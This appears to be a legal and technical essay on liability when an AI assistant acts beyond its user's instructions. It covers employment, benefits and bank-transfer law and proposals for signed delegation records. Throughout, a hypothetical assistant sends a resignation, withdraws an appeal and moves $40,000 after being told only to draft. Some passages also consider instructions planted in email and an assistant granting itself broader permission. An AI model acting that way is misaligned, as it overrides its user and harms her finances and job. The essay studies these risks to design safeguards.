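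The two approaches differ most when the recipient also uses software. Suppose Dana's assistant left "DRAFT, DO NOT SEND" in the subject line, and her employer's personnel system accepted the resignation automatically. Anyone who read the email would have known that something was wrong. Under the majority's test, the employer could say that nobody had read it and that the system's programmer had never planned to exploit mistaken resignations. Dana would have to argue that the programmer should have foreseen the problem, and probably also show unconscionable conduct. Judge Mance's test gives a better result here, because an employer should not gain a legal advantage by having software process its mail instead of a person.

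The majority confined its reasoning to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. Boonen could explain his fallback price because he had chosen it, but the developer of a language model cannot explain a particular resignation that way and knows nothing about Dana or her employer. The trial judge expected the law to develop for computers that could be said to have a mind of their own, and left that problem for another case. A court might look instead to the person running the agent, whose knowledge the majority also considered relevant. For a message like Dana's, that person is the user, who knew she had not agreed to send it.

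### Rules that a person must sign for herself

Some agencies avoid these inquiries by requiring a named person to enter the signature. The US Patent and Trademark Office accepts a typed signature between two forward slashes, such as /Jane Smith/, but its patent and trademark rules both require the signer to enter it herself. Under the trademark rules, a lawyer or secretary can't type it for her, even with her permission.

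The office issued guidance in April 2024 applying these rules to AI. People may use AI tools to prepare documents, but a person must still sign them. By presenting a document to the office, that person also certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into its contents, and relying on the AI tool's accuracy does not count as a reasonable inquiry. The signature thus identifies someone who has taken responsibility for the filing, since a program cannot take that responsibility.

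This is stricter than the rule in *Mehta*, where an authorised agent could have signed. If Dana's benefits agency had a similar rule and treated filings that broke it as invalid, the withdrawal of her appeal would fail because she had not entered the signature herself, even if she had told the assistant to file it. She would not need to show what the agency believed or whether she had been careless.

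The agency still couldn't tell from the form who had typed her name. The rule would help Dana once she proved what happened, but it would not have kept the agency from closing her file that evening.

It could also hurt claimants who rely on an assistant for filings they want. Suppose Dana had approved an appeal on the last day to file, and her assistant had typed her name on the form. If the agency rejected the form because she hadn't signed it herself, she would lose her chance to appeal even though she had meant to file. An agency could reduce that risk by requiring a personal signature when a claimant gives up a right, but letting her correct a defective signature when she is trying to claim one.

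## The view that the institution bears the loss unless it checked

Dana's bank paid $40,000 on an order she says was not hers. Under US payment law, the bank bears the loss from an unauthorized order unless certain conditions allow it to pass the loss to the customer.

The official comments to the law on business transfers explain why banks carry this burden. Banks generally decide which security checks their customers can use, and they are best placed to judge how well those checks work. A bank also sees enough transfers to know what a normal one looks like, and it can spread its losses over all its customers, while Dana would bear the loss from a bad transfer alone. This reasoning resembles the argument that a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, but payment law sets its rules in advance, one set for businesses and another for consumers, instead of deciding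 in each case who that was.

### Business transfers under Article 4A

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law that every US state has adopted in nearly the same form, covers business transfers. A dispute over an order can go through four steps:

1. Under section 202, which the New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (2025) reproduces, an order binds the customer if she authorized it or if agency law binds her to it. The drafters expected this rule to be of little use to banks, which often see only a message on a screen.
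2. Otherwise, the order still binds her if she and the bank had agreed on a security procedure and the procedure was commercially reasonable. The bank must also prove that it acted in good faith, followed the procedure, and respected any recorded instruction from her about which orders to accept.
3. Even then, she can escape under section 203, which appears in the Code of Virginia's *Unenforceability of certain verified payment orders*. She must prove that the order did not come, directly or indirectly, from a person she had entrusted with payments, or from one who got access through her systems or through information she controlled. It makes no difference whether she was at fault.
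4. If the bank ends up with the loss, it must refund her with interest. Under the Vermont Statutes Online's *Refund of payment and duty of customer to report*, a customer who carelessly takes more than 90 days to report the problem forfeits the interest but not the refund.

A judge decides whether a procedure was commercially reasonable. The judge considers what the customer asked for, the size, type and frequency of her usual orders, the alternatives the bank offered, and the procedures similar banks and customers use. If she refused a reasonable procedure and agreed in writing to be bound by orders that pass the procedure she chose instead, the chosen procedure counts as reasonable.

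Patco, a small construction company in Maine, used online banking mainly for payroll. It paid its staff on Fridays, from computers in its own offices, and never sent more than $36,634.74. In May 2009, thieves used an employee's password and the answers to her security questions to order six payments totalling $588,851.26. The bank's software gave the first payment a risk score of 790 out of 1,000, when Patco's usual scores ranged from 10 to 214. Nobody at the bank reviewed the payment, and it went through. The bank blocked or recovered part of the total, but Patco still lost $345,444.43.

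In *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the bank's security procedure was not commercially reasonable. The bank had lowered the amount that triggered security questions from $100,000 to $1, so Patco's staff had to type the answers for every payment. That gave any spyware on their computers more chances to record the answers, and suspicious payments faced no more questions than routine ones. The court stressed that it reached its conclusion by considering these failures together with the bank's failure to act on its own warnings. It did not award Patco the money but sent the case back to the trial court, leaving open what duties Article 4A placed on Patco.

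The bank's contract stated that use of the password "constitutes authentication of all transactions performed by you or on your behalf". Under Article 4A, the parties generally can't contract out of the rules on who bears the loss, and the clause did not protect the bank. On the strict view that a message binds the account holder, such a clause might have decided the case in the bank's favor.

Choice Escrow, a Missouri company that held money for people buying and selling property, lost $440,000 in March 2010 after a virus captured an employee's login and let a thief imitate her computer. The company's bank, BancorpSouth, had offered it "dual control", under which a second employee with a separate login approves each payment. Choice declined and signed a waiver. It declined again four months before the theft, when a director explained that one employee was often alone in the office and that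 dual control would be difficult "unless we all shared pass words". Choice had also turned down a daily limit on transfers.

In *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014), the Eighth Circuit left the loss with Choice, the company. Choice had argued that a reasonable procedure requires a person to check every order for irregularities. The court disagreed, quoting the official comment that the law should encourage reasonable safeguards without turning banks into "insurers against fraud". BancorpSouth's offer of dual control mattered a good deal. The bank's other checks might have been inadequate without it, according to the NextGen Financial Services Report's *An Enhanced Standard of Commercial Reasonableness for Security Procedures* (2021).

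Both cases involved thieves, and the checks were designed to spot strangers. Patco's score rose because the thieves used an unfamiliar computer and internet address and ordered payment of an unusual amount. An AI agent working in the customer's own browser would set off only the warning about the amount. A bank could therefore have a reasonable procedure and still carry out an order that the agent's user had forbidden.

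### Consumer transfers under Regulation E

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, implemented by Regulation E, protects consumers but excludes transfers over wire networks such as Fedwire. Tang (2026), in *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, therefore places all wires under Article 4A. The First Circuit remarked in a footnote that the 1978 act covers consumer wires, but Tang's reading is safer because of the exclusion. Dana's rights may therefore depend on whether her assistant chose "wire" or an ordinary transfer from the bank's menu.

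For an unauthorized transfer that Regulation E covers, the consumer's share of the loss depends on how quickly she reports it:

- If someone uses her lost or stolen card or code, she bears up to $50, provided she tells the bank within two business days of learning of the loss or theft.
- If she takes longer, she bears up to $500.
- If she doesn't report an unauthorized transfer within 60 days of the bank's sending the statement that shows it, she faces unlimited liability for later transfers that a timely report would have prevented.

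Wolters Kluwer's *Consumer's Liability for Unauthorized Transfers* explains that the $50 and $500 limits apply only after the loss or theft of an access device, the regulation's term for a card, code or other means of access to an account. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, summarises the limits as if they applied to every unauthorized transfer. Dana hadn't lost an access device, and she found out about the transfer the next morning. If she reports it promptly and it counts as unauthorized, she should owe nothing.

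Her carelessness can't change that. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the regulation, gives the example of a customer who keeps her protection even though she wrote her PIN on her debit card. A bank also can't increase a customer's liability by contract, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* points out. Under estoppel, by contrast, Dana's care in choosing and supervising her assistant could decide the case.

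This protection has a large exception. A transfer doesn't count as unauthorized if the consumer "furnished" the access device to the person who made it, unless she had already told the bank that this person was no longer allowed to make transfers. If you lend your debit card and PIN to a friend to buy groceries and he empties your account, you bear the loss.

### Whether software is a person and a login is furnished

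In the copy on the legal database Lexaris, the regulation defines a person as "a natural person or an organization", and a program is neither. At first sight this helps Dana, because she can't have furnished an access device to a "person" if only a program received it.

But the same word appears in the definition of an unauthorized transfer, which requires that "a person other than the consumer" initiated the transfer without actual authority and without benefit to the consumer. If the assistant is not a person, the bank can reply that Dana was the only person involved and was acting through a tool. Dana would do better to argue that the company behind the assistant initiated the transfer. The company counts as a person because it is an organization, and she had told its product not to send anything. The bank could then argue, however, that she had furnished the company with access.

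Dana would then have to show that she did not furnish the assistant with a means of access to her account. Her position is better here than with the benefits agency, because she never gave the assistant her bank password. She logged in herself and let it work in the open browser. The bank would answer that an open session is a "means of access" like any other. The purpose of the exception favours the bank, since a bank can't see who is clicking in either case. Dana can respond that the regulation seems to mean something a consumer holds and can hand over. Saying that she allowed only drafting wouldn't help her, because the exception exists for people who go beyond what the consumer allowed.

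The law requires the bank to prove that a transfer was authorized, which could matter in a close case. Records of a correct login show that someone used Dana's access, but she has a written instruction suggesting that she did not authorize the transfer.

The analysis changes again if a stranger planted instructions in Dana's email. Davis Wright Tremaine (2021), a law firm, noted that under the regulation's plain wording, a consumer who is tricked into handing over access has still furnished it. The CFPB disagrees. Under its *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, a consumer has not furnished an access device if a fraudster induced her to share her account information. That answer doesn't quite cover Dana, who gave the assistant access willingly and was not deceived. Her best argument would be that the stranger initiated the transfer and that she had furnished nothing to him.

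Practitioners disagree about whether the question of who bears the loss is settled. Tang, a lawyer at Goodwin Procter, thinks it largely is: users who share their login with a person or an AI must accept the resulting payments, unless they had already told the bank that they were withdrawing permission or the bank failed to follow its own security procedures. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warns banks that they may have to pay for agents' mistakes. He asks whether an agent that buys 260 chicken nuggets has in effect stolen the debit card, and whether its user was fraudulently induced to share her card number by a promise that the agent wouldn't do such a thing. The second suggestion is weak unless the agent's supplier knew the promise was false.

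The Consumer Bankers Association held a two-day symposium in the autumn of 2025 with banks, technology companies, regulators and consumer advocates. Its paper calls the access-device exception the core question for agents and leaves it open. The unresolved issues include whether a consumer who authorizes an agent has "provided" an access device, and what happens if the agent exceeds its authority or someone compromises it. The association doesn't claim that the exception applies, although banks would save money if it did. The paper raises the concern that uncovered losses could be costly for consumers, and it suggests private rules for everyone involved, modeled on the card networks' zero-liability policies.

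Tang's reading is persuasive when a user types her password into an assistant run by a company. It is less persuasive when a program runs on the user's own machine or works in a session she opened. Tang doesn't discuss the definition of "person". Credit cards are subject to a different test, under which a charge is authorized if the user of the card had actual, implied or apparent authority, so the difficulties with apparent authority also arise for credit cards.

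The supplier of an assistant could also take on a bank's duties. According to the CFPB, a "financial institution" includes any company that issues an access device and agrees with a consumer to provide electronic transfers. A company that gave its users a payment card for their agents to use might qualify, but Dana's supplier issued no such device.

### Who loses Dana's $40,000

The table covers cases where nobody can recover the money from the payee. The consumer lines apply to an ordinary transfer. If Dana the consumer sent a wire, the business lines apply to her instead.

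| Dana's account and the reading | Dana loses | The bank loses |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer: the assistant is a tool, so Dana made the transfer | $40,000 | Nothing |
| Consumer: the supplier made it with access she furnished | $40,000 | Nothing |
| Consumer: the supplier made it, but she furnished no access device | Nothing | $40,000 |
| Business: the bank followed a reasonable agreed procedure | $40,000 | Nothing |
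| Business: the procedure was unreasonable and agency law does not bind Dana | Nothing | $40,000 plus interest |
| Business: the procedure was unreasonable but agency law binds Dana | $40,000 | Nothing |

As a consumer, Dana recovers either everything or nothing, depending on a few words that Congress and the regulators chose with human users in mind. Her position would be much safer if she had told the bank a week earlier that the assistant could no longer make transfers. The exception would then not apply, and she could argue that the bank must refund the money even if it couldn't tell the assistant's clicks from hers. The risk of having to pay such refunds gives banks a reason to block agents altogether.

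As a business customer, she would probably lose. If the bank's procedure was reasonable, section 203 would require her to prove that no person with access through her had caused the order. She could again argue that a program is not a person. The UCC's definition of a person, reproduced by the North Carolina General Assembly with the code's 2022 amendments, lists individuals, companies and other legal or commercial entities. The bank would reply that the supplier is a company, and therefore a person, and had access to her account. A court would probably agree with the bank, because section 203 makes the customer bear the risk of access obtained through her.

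Her instruction to the assistant doesn't count as an instruction to the bank. But suppose she had emailed the bank the month before, telling it to accept no order above $5,000 until someone had phoned her. If that instruction didn't conflict with her account agreement and the bank ignored it, the bank could not rely on its security procedure to pass the loss to her.

If Dana had clicked "approve" while on the phone, she would have authorized the transfer herself and would lose the $40,000 whichever kind of account she had.

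A customer who loses against the bank can still seek compensation from the company behind the assistant. Tang considers this the real legal risk, because no payment statute settles such a claim and the outcome depends on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

European payment law depends less on whether the customer gave someone access. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive of 2015, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it in the form she and her bank had agreed on. If she denies having consented, a record that someone used her credentials is not necessarily enough to prove that she did. The bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day.

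The payer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if someone misused her card or login. She bears the whole loss if she acted fraudulently, or if she intentionally or through gross negligence broke her duty to protect her credentials. If the bank failed to require strong authentication, meaning proof from at least two independent sources such as a password and a phone, she bears nothing unless she acted fraudulently. The UK kept this scheme after leaving the EU, with a limit of £35.

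A European court would therefore ask whether Dana had consented in the agreed form and, if she hadn't, whether letting an assistant into her account was grossly negligent. Many careful people use such products, so gross negligence would be hard to prove. The bank might do better to argue that she knowingly broke a term against sharing access. But European law allows licensed payment companies to start payments from a customer's account at her request. If such a company is at fault, the bank refunds the customer and then recovers the money from the company. This is tidier than the American arrangement, but it helps only users whose supplier holds a licence. EU rules also tie the approval of most online payments to a specific amount and payee, so the outcome would depend heavily on who completed that step.

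The 2015 directive still governed payments in 2026. EU negotiators had provisionally agreed on a replacement in November 2025, but its main rules apply only after a long transition. The agreed text extends refunds to customers deceived by a fraudster posing as their bank. The UK has gone further since October 2024, requiring banks to reimburse most consumers whom fraudsters trick into making a domestic transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost equally.

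These newer protections apply only when there is a fraudster, so they would not help Dana if her assistant merely disobeyed her. She would have a better claim if a stranger had planted instructions in her email, though the bank could object that the stranger had deceived a program and not a customer.

### The joint committee on fraudulent payments

In the United States, the two bodies responsible for the UCC have begun to reconsider how it allocates losses. The Uniform Law Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026) announced a joint committee with the American Law Institute on fraudulent checks and wire transfers. The committee is to work "on a fast track" and may propose changes to Article 4A and the articles on checks, or only new official comments.

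The announcement is about fraud and doesn't mention AI agents. An order that an agent sends because it misread its user is unauthorized but not fraudulent, so the committee could finish its work without addressing Dana's case. The committee could also resolve much of the problem in a short comment, for instance by stating whether a program's acts count as those of a "person" under section 203. Even a full rewrite of Article 4A wouldn't change Regulation E, because that regulation is based on a federal statute.

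### Employers and agencies

Article 4A depends on an agreement that Dana and her employer never made. Few employment contracts specify how the employer will verify a resignation. The employer has her email address on file and may treat a match with it as a check.

For payments, the 2022 amendments state that requiring an order to come from a known email address "is not by itself a security procedure". The New York State Senate's *Security Procedure* contains the same rule, in force since June 2026. A bank that relies on the address alone can no longer use the second step to shift the loss to its customer. The rule doesn't apply to resignations, but Dana could cite it as evidence that lawmakers don't think a familiar address is enough security on its own.

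If a court or legislature extended the model to employers, an employer that had not agreed on a procedure with Dana would bear the loss unless she had authorized the resignation or agency law bound her to it. Her employer could protect itself by writing into its contracts that a resignation takes effect only after the personnel office has called the employee on a number she gave when hired. This would take little effort, because people seldom resign.

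The reasons for making banks bear the loss apply less well to employers, however. A bank designs its payment website and processes orders all day. A company with twelve employees uses the same email as everybody else, might see one resignation a year, and has nobody to spread a loss across. A refund also puts a bank's customer back almost where she was, whereas returning Dana to her job may mean breaking a promise to the person who has accepted it. It seems fair to require a small employer to telephone the employee to check a resignation, but not to make it fully liable for every false one.

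The benefits agency is much more like a bank. It built the website, decided that a password was enough to withdraw an appeal, and handles enough appeals to notice an odd one. It can spread the cost of errors across a public budget, and reopening a file doesn't harm a third party the way reinstating Dana might. The main obstacle is the deadline. If the law doesn't let the agency revive an appeal after the time limit, only a legislature can provide the equivalent of a refund.

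Employees and claimants would also face a risk under this model. Once a bank has followed a reasonable procedure, the order binds the customer "whether or not authorized". If Dana's employer confirmed resignations by sending a code to her email, her assistant could read the code and enter it, and she might then lose a job she had never agreed to leave. Employers could also write procedures that favor themselves, such as a clause making any message from the employee's account conclusive. Article 4A prevents banks from doing this by requiring a judge to find the procedure reasonable, and a version for employers would need the same safeguard.

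## The view that agent messages should carry proof of origin and authority

A bank or an employer can check a message only against what it already knows about the sender. Some engineers would prefer messages to carry proof of where they came from and what the account holder had allowed. If Dana's resignation had arrived with proof that her assistant was allowed to draft messages but not send them, her employer would have had no reason to accept it.

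### What a mark could prove

A mark on a message could show that an AI wrote the text, that a particular agent sent it, or that a person authorized the act. Dana's employer needs to know whether she authorized the resignation.

Knowing that an AI wrote a resignation letter does little to show whether the employee authorized it. Many people who want to resign ask a chatbot to write the letter, and an agent could send a letter without permission even if its user had typed it herself. Some developers build a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, into the text their models produce. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) note in *IDs for AI Systems* that watermarks are meant to show that content came from an AI, not to describe the particular system.

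If the employer knew the agent's name, it would know whom to contact, but not whether Dana had authorized the message. She had chosen the assistant herself, and it still disobeyed her. Flanagan (2026) wrote *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* after a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. She writes that knowing which software is making a request reveals very little about whether to allow it, and that a service can sometimes confirm an agent's authority without learning who granted it. That might be enough for a shop, which mostly needs to be paid, but Dana's employer needs to know that the authority came from Dana, because it is her job that would end.

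### Identifying the agent

Chan and colleagues propose giving each instance of an AI system, roughly one user's chat session, its own identifier. Two sessions with the same model can behave very differently if their users gave different instructions or if an attacker has hijacked one of them. The company that runs the assistant would generate the identifier and attach information such as the system's documentation, a list of past incidents, and links to any instances that created this one or that this one created.

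The company would sign this package digitally. A recipient would check that the signature is the company's and that nobody altered the package on the way. It would also check that the package belongs to the instance that sent the message, since an attacker could otherwise copy a genuine identifier onto their own agent's output. The recipient would still have to decide whether to trust the company.

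With such an identifier, Dana's employer could have reported the resignation to the company behind her assistant, and that company could have found the conversation in which she told it not to send. That would help establish what happened, but only after the employer had accepted the resignation and offered her job to someone else. The company could also shut down a malfunctioning instance, which would prevent more messages but not recall the ones already sent. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments. They think identifiers are most justified where an AI system makes financial transactions or contacts real people.

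An IETF working group called Web Bot Auth is developing a simpler scheme for websites. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the September draft, which works as follows:

1. The company that provides the agent publishes a set of public keys at a web address.
2. When the agent requests a page or submits a form, it signs part of the request with a matching private key and includes the address of the public keys.
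3. The website fetches the keys, or uses a recent copy, and checks the signature.

The signature has to cover the website's address and an expiry time, which the draft recommends setting no more than 24 hours ahead. It doesn't have to cover the particular page or the contents of a form. If Dana's assistant signed only the minimum when it looked at her appeal, someone who copied the signature could, until it expired, attach it to a request to withdraw the appeal. An agent can sign more of the request to prevent this.

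According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether the request is authorized. The draft also has no procedure for revoking a key. A provider whose key is stolen can delete it from the published set, but websites may keep accepting it until their copies of the set expire.

With the scheme, Dana's benefits agency could have learned that software had submitted the withdrawal, and it might then have asked her about it. The scheme would not have helped her employer, because it covers web requests, not email.

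### Recording what the person allowed

In Luitel's shirt example, every company's log is accurate, but only the log of the company behind the agent contains the instruction not to buy. The logs are also hard to match, because the retailer may recognise that company but not the particular agent, and the payment service may use a different label for the customer.

Luitel proposes attaching the shopper's limit to the agent's request. The company behind the agent would turn her words into a rule, such as "search for 15 minutes and buy nothing", and ask her to approve it. It would then sign a record linking the rule to her account, the agent and the task. A reference number for the task would appear in every company's log. At checkout, the retailer would compare the order with the rule and refuse the order.

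South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, describe a similar scheme that extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, a standard that lets people log in to one service with an account from another. It uses three tokens:

- The user's ID token identifies her. Her login provider, which might be Google, signs it after she logs in.
- The agent's ID token identifies the agent, which she registers with the same provider, and can describe its abilities and limitations.
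- The delegation token refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do for her. She signs this one herself.

When a service receives a request from the agent, it checks the signatures, checks that the tokens belong together, and compares the request with the limits. The delegation token can include an expiry time and an address where the service can ask whether the user has withdrawn her permission.

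The company signs Luitel's record, while the user signs the delegation token. This could matter if Dana and the company later disagree about what she allowed, because a record signed only by the company is evidence made by one party to the dispute. Dana's signature would be better evidence, but only if her assistant could not use her signing key. An assistant that controls the device holding the key might be able to use it to grant itself broader permission.

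Turning ordinary language into enforceable limits is also difficult. South and colleagues consider written instructions to a model too unreliable to be the only safeguard, since a phrase like "private emails" can mean different things in different contexts. They would have a language model translate the instructions into formal rules for the user to review. They would rely mainly on limits to the files, accounts and tools an agent can reach, because ordinary software can enforce these even if someone has tricked the model. Limits on tasks are harder to write as rules, though "draft but don't send" is one of the easier ones because a mail service can distinguish a request to send from one to save a draft.

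### A delegation record for Dana's resignation

A delegation record is a signed, checkable statement of which agent may do what, for whom, within what limits and until when. Dana's might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Account holder | Dana, as identified by her login provider |
| Agent | Her email assistant, in the session she opened this morning |
| Task | Prepare a resignation letter to her employer |
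| Allowed | Read her employer's emails; create and edit drafts |
| Forbidden | Send, reply or forward; pass this permission to another agent |
| Expiry | 6 p.m. today |
| Withdrawal | An address where a service can ask whether Dana has cancelled the record |
| Signature | Dana's, made with a key the assistant cannot use |

When the assistant tries to save a draft, Gmail checks the record, finds that it allows drafting, and saves the letter. When the assistant then tries to send the letter, Gmail blocks it, so the employer doesn't receive it. Gmail is the best place for the check because the assistant can't send from her Gmail address without Google's servers. But Google would have to build the check, since Gmail's current permissions don't separate drafting from sending.

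If Gmail didn't check, the employer could, as long as the record arrived with the email. But an assistant that ignored Dana's instruction might also leave out the record, and its email would then look like one she had typed. To be safe, the employer would have to refuse every resignation without a record, including those from employees who had never used an agent.

Dana might cancel the record at noon. A service that checked for cancellation before every action would stop the assistant immediately, while one that checked only the expiry time would let it keep drafting until six.

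The record would stop an assistant that overstepped its task. It would also stop one that followed a stranger's planted instructions, because the stranger couldn't change the limits Dana had signed. It would not help if Dana wrote "let's get these out of the way today", the language model translated that into a rule that allowed sending, and she approved the rule without reading it.

In that case the record would weaken her position. If the employer had read in it that she allowed the assistant to send her resignation, the employer would have the evidence of apparent authority it otherwise lacks. If the permission were vaguer, such as "handle my correspondence with work", a court would have to decide whether the employer could reasonably think it included resigning.

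A record could also strengthen Dana's case against her bank if she were a business customer. Under Article 4A, a bank generally can't use its security procedure to shift a loss to a customer whose instruction it ignored. If the bank had received a record forbidding transfers, she could argue that the record counted as an instruction. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a company's log of its agent's actions could also help the company show that the user had authorized them.

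### Signed payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies the same idea to purchases, using signed records called mandates. A checkout mandate covers the goods and the terms of sale, and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate authorizes the payment. An open mandate of either kind sets limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find, while a closed one approves one specific purchase.

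If the user is present, she sees the final purchase and approves it herself. If she isn't, she approves limits in advance, and the agent later fills in and approves the closed mandates within those limits. In both cases, the companies that verify mandates receive closed ones. After the merchant's payment processor accepts or rejects the payment, a signed receipt goes back to the agent and to the service that holds the user's payment credentials.

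Luitel's shopper didn't want to buy anything, so she would not have approved a mandate, and her agent should have been unable to produce a valid one for the shirt. But if the retailer also accepted orders through her existing account, the agent could have bought the shirt without one. Once a payment has gone through, the buyer needs a refund, because cancelling a permission doesn't return the money. Luitel notes that AP2 does not specify who bears the loss.

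AP2 doesn't fit Dana's $40,000 transfer well because she was moving savings and had no merchant or goods to describe. Its use also appears limited so far. Lumar, which makes website analysis software, reports that the protocol went to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for login standards, in April 2026. As of 28 July, Lumar knew of early pilots but no verified use by an outside company in a live product.

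### Marking email

Since 2004, email standards have included a hidden line called "Auto-Submitted", which a program can add to a message that no person sent by hand. Its main use is to stop automatic replies from answering one another endlessly.

The sending program adds the line, and no user signs it. If the mail provider's DKIM signature covers it, the recipient can check that nobody changed it in transit. The line states no limits and grants no permission that anyone could withdraw. Even if Dana's assistant had added it, her employer would have learned only that the message was automatic, and only if its mail software displayed the line or someone looked for it.

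### The work at NIST

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), and asked for comments on a possible project. Among other things, NIST asked how an agent could prove its authority to take a specific action, and how to trace that action back to a person's authorization.

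The proposed project focuses on agents that organisations use internally, where they have more control over the agents and the systems those agents reach. It initially excludes "external agents from untrusted sources", though Booth and colleagues write that later stages could cover public-facing or individual agents. Starting with internal agents is understandable, since a company can give its own agents identities and switch them off. But Dana's assistant is an outside agent to her employer, her bank and her benefits agency, so the first stage will not address her case.

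The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo's (2026) description of a talk he was due to give in November. NIST's August blog post, *Back to the Future*, draws on those responses. It warns that people who give agents their own passwords let the agents impersonate them, and it acknowledges that businesses may struggle to tell a consumer's agent from a human. The FIDO Alliance is looking at credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but this work is at an early stage.

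In October, Booth and three colleagues added a second post to the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has a summary of the comments and a collection of resources. In mid-November the project was still inviting comments.

The AI AGENT Act, a Senate bill from July 2026, would direct NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority to an agent. Luitel observes that the bill wouldn't expressly require linked evidence from the user's instruction to the final outcome. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported that Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said the government did not yet have a unified way to establish AI agents' identity across agencies.

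### Whether disclosure laws apply

Some laws already require people or companies to disclose the use of AI. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act is the broadest. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the article applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027 to meet one of the article's requirements, marking AI-generated content. The Commission also began work on guidelines and a voluntary code of practice.

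Article 50(1) requires providers to design AI systems intended to interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Dana's assistant interacts directly with Dana, but it is less clear whether it also does so with the personnel officer who reads its email. The officer could argue that it does, since the assistant wrote to her and might answer her reply. The provider could respond that Dana is the one communicating and the assistant is only her tool.

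Even if the officer is right, a notice that an AI sent the email would not show whether Dana had approved it. Chan and colleagues make the related point that, under this duty, people may learn they are dealing with an AI but not which one.

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate text to mark the text as artificially generated, in a form that software can read. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt. The mark would show that an AI wrote Dana's resignation, which is the claim that helps her employer least. A separate duty to disclose AI-generated text applies only to text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, so it does not cover a private email.

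US state laws mostly protect consumers from businesses. California's bot law, in force since 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. It defines a bot as an online account whose activity is entirely or almost entirely automated. Dana writes some of the emails from her Gmail account herself, and her assistant was neither selling anything nor campaigning.

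Utah requires a business to disclose its use of generative AI if a consumer clearly asks, and to volunteer the information in some higher-risk services. Maine prohibits businesses from using chatbots in ways that could mislead consumers into thinking they are dealing with a human, unless the business tells them they are not. These laws offer little to the institutions in Dana's case, because they are receiving messages from an individual's AI.

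### How many agents identify themselves

The 2025 AI Agent Index, in which academic researchers documented 30 prominent agents, found that most did not disclose by default to users or third parties that they were AI. The researchers relied largely on what developers had published, so an agent could identify itself in practice without the index recording it. The index also counts products rather than messages, so if a few popular agents identified themselves, a large share of agent messages could include that disclosure even though most products did not provide it.

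OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its web requests since 2025, using the method that Web Bot Auth builds on. This shows that signing is practical for a widely used product. But Meunier and Major write that most web requests have no signature, and a signed web request doesn't help someone reading an email.

### Messages without a mark

An agent that works in Dana's browser can send requests that look like hers, with no signature or delegation record. Meunier and Major accept that their scheme depends on honest agents that want websites to recognise them. They also warn websites not to infer from a missing signature that the sender is human, automated or trying to hide.

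Supporters can answer that institutions don't have to treat every unmarked request alike. Chan and colleagues suggest that services could limit how fast unidentified systems may act, or require identifiers for large payments. Speed limits help against an agent that floods a website, but Dana's assistant needed only one message to each institution. Requiring identifiers for large payments would help her bank more, but the rule would also have to apply to customers who click for themselves, since the bank can't tell which customers are using agents.

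Another answer is to make sending messages with proof more convenient than sending them without it. NIST argues that consumers will keep sharing their passwords unless the secure path is also the easy one. That seems right for routine tasks. If an agent could file an appeal faster through an official connection than by clicking through a website, most suppliers would probably use the connection. The recipient would still be exposed to agents whose suppliers didn't.

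A mark can also be wrong. Chan and colleagues worry that an attacker could make his agent look like somebody else's, and that an innocent user might lack the expertise to prove the agent wasn't theirs. So they advise against treating an identifier as conclusive. Dana would want the same caution for delegation records, because a forged one would be harder to disown than an ordinary email.

### People who rely on assistants

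Some people use an agent because they can't easily use a website themselves, and Flanagan gives the example of someone with a disability. If a benefits agency delayed or rejected every message with an AI mark, such a claimant could miss a deadline that others would meet. The mark might also reveal a disability she had never disclosed to the agency.

South and colleagues see delegation as a way to avoid such exclusion, because a service that can confirm that an agent is acting for a real person has less reason to ban all agents. This works only if the service uses the proof to let people in, which the technology doesn't require. The agency would do better to ask everyone for proof that the claimant authorized a withdrawal, without recording whether she used an assistant. This would help Dana without singling out people who depend on agents, though claimants who have trouble with digital signatures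 would need another way to give that proof.

### Tracking

If an agent shows the same identifier everywhere, the institutions it deals with can combine what they know about its user. Chan and colleagues compare this to how cookies track people across websites. The tracking could be worse with agents, because a request may reveal what the user is trying to achieve. Flanagan imagines someone asking an agent to book a flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. Dana, who is considering another job, has the same reason to keep her assistant's dealings separate.

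Several features could reduce the risk. Luitel's task reference would contain no name or account number, expire quickly and be visible only to the companies involved in the task. South and colleagues discuss credentials that let a user prove one fact, such as her permission to file a form, without revealing the rest. Meunier and Major advise against signing keys tied to individual people. That suits a scheme for recognising companies' software but is of little use for proving what Dana allowed.

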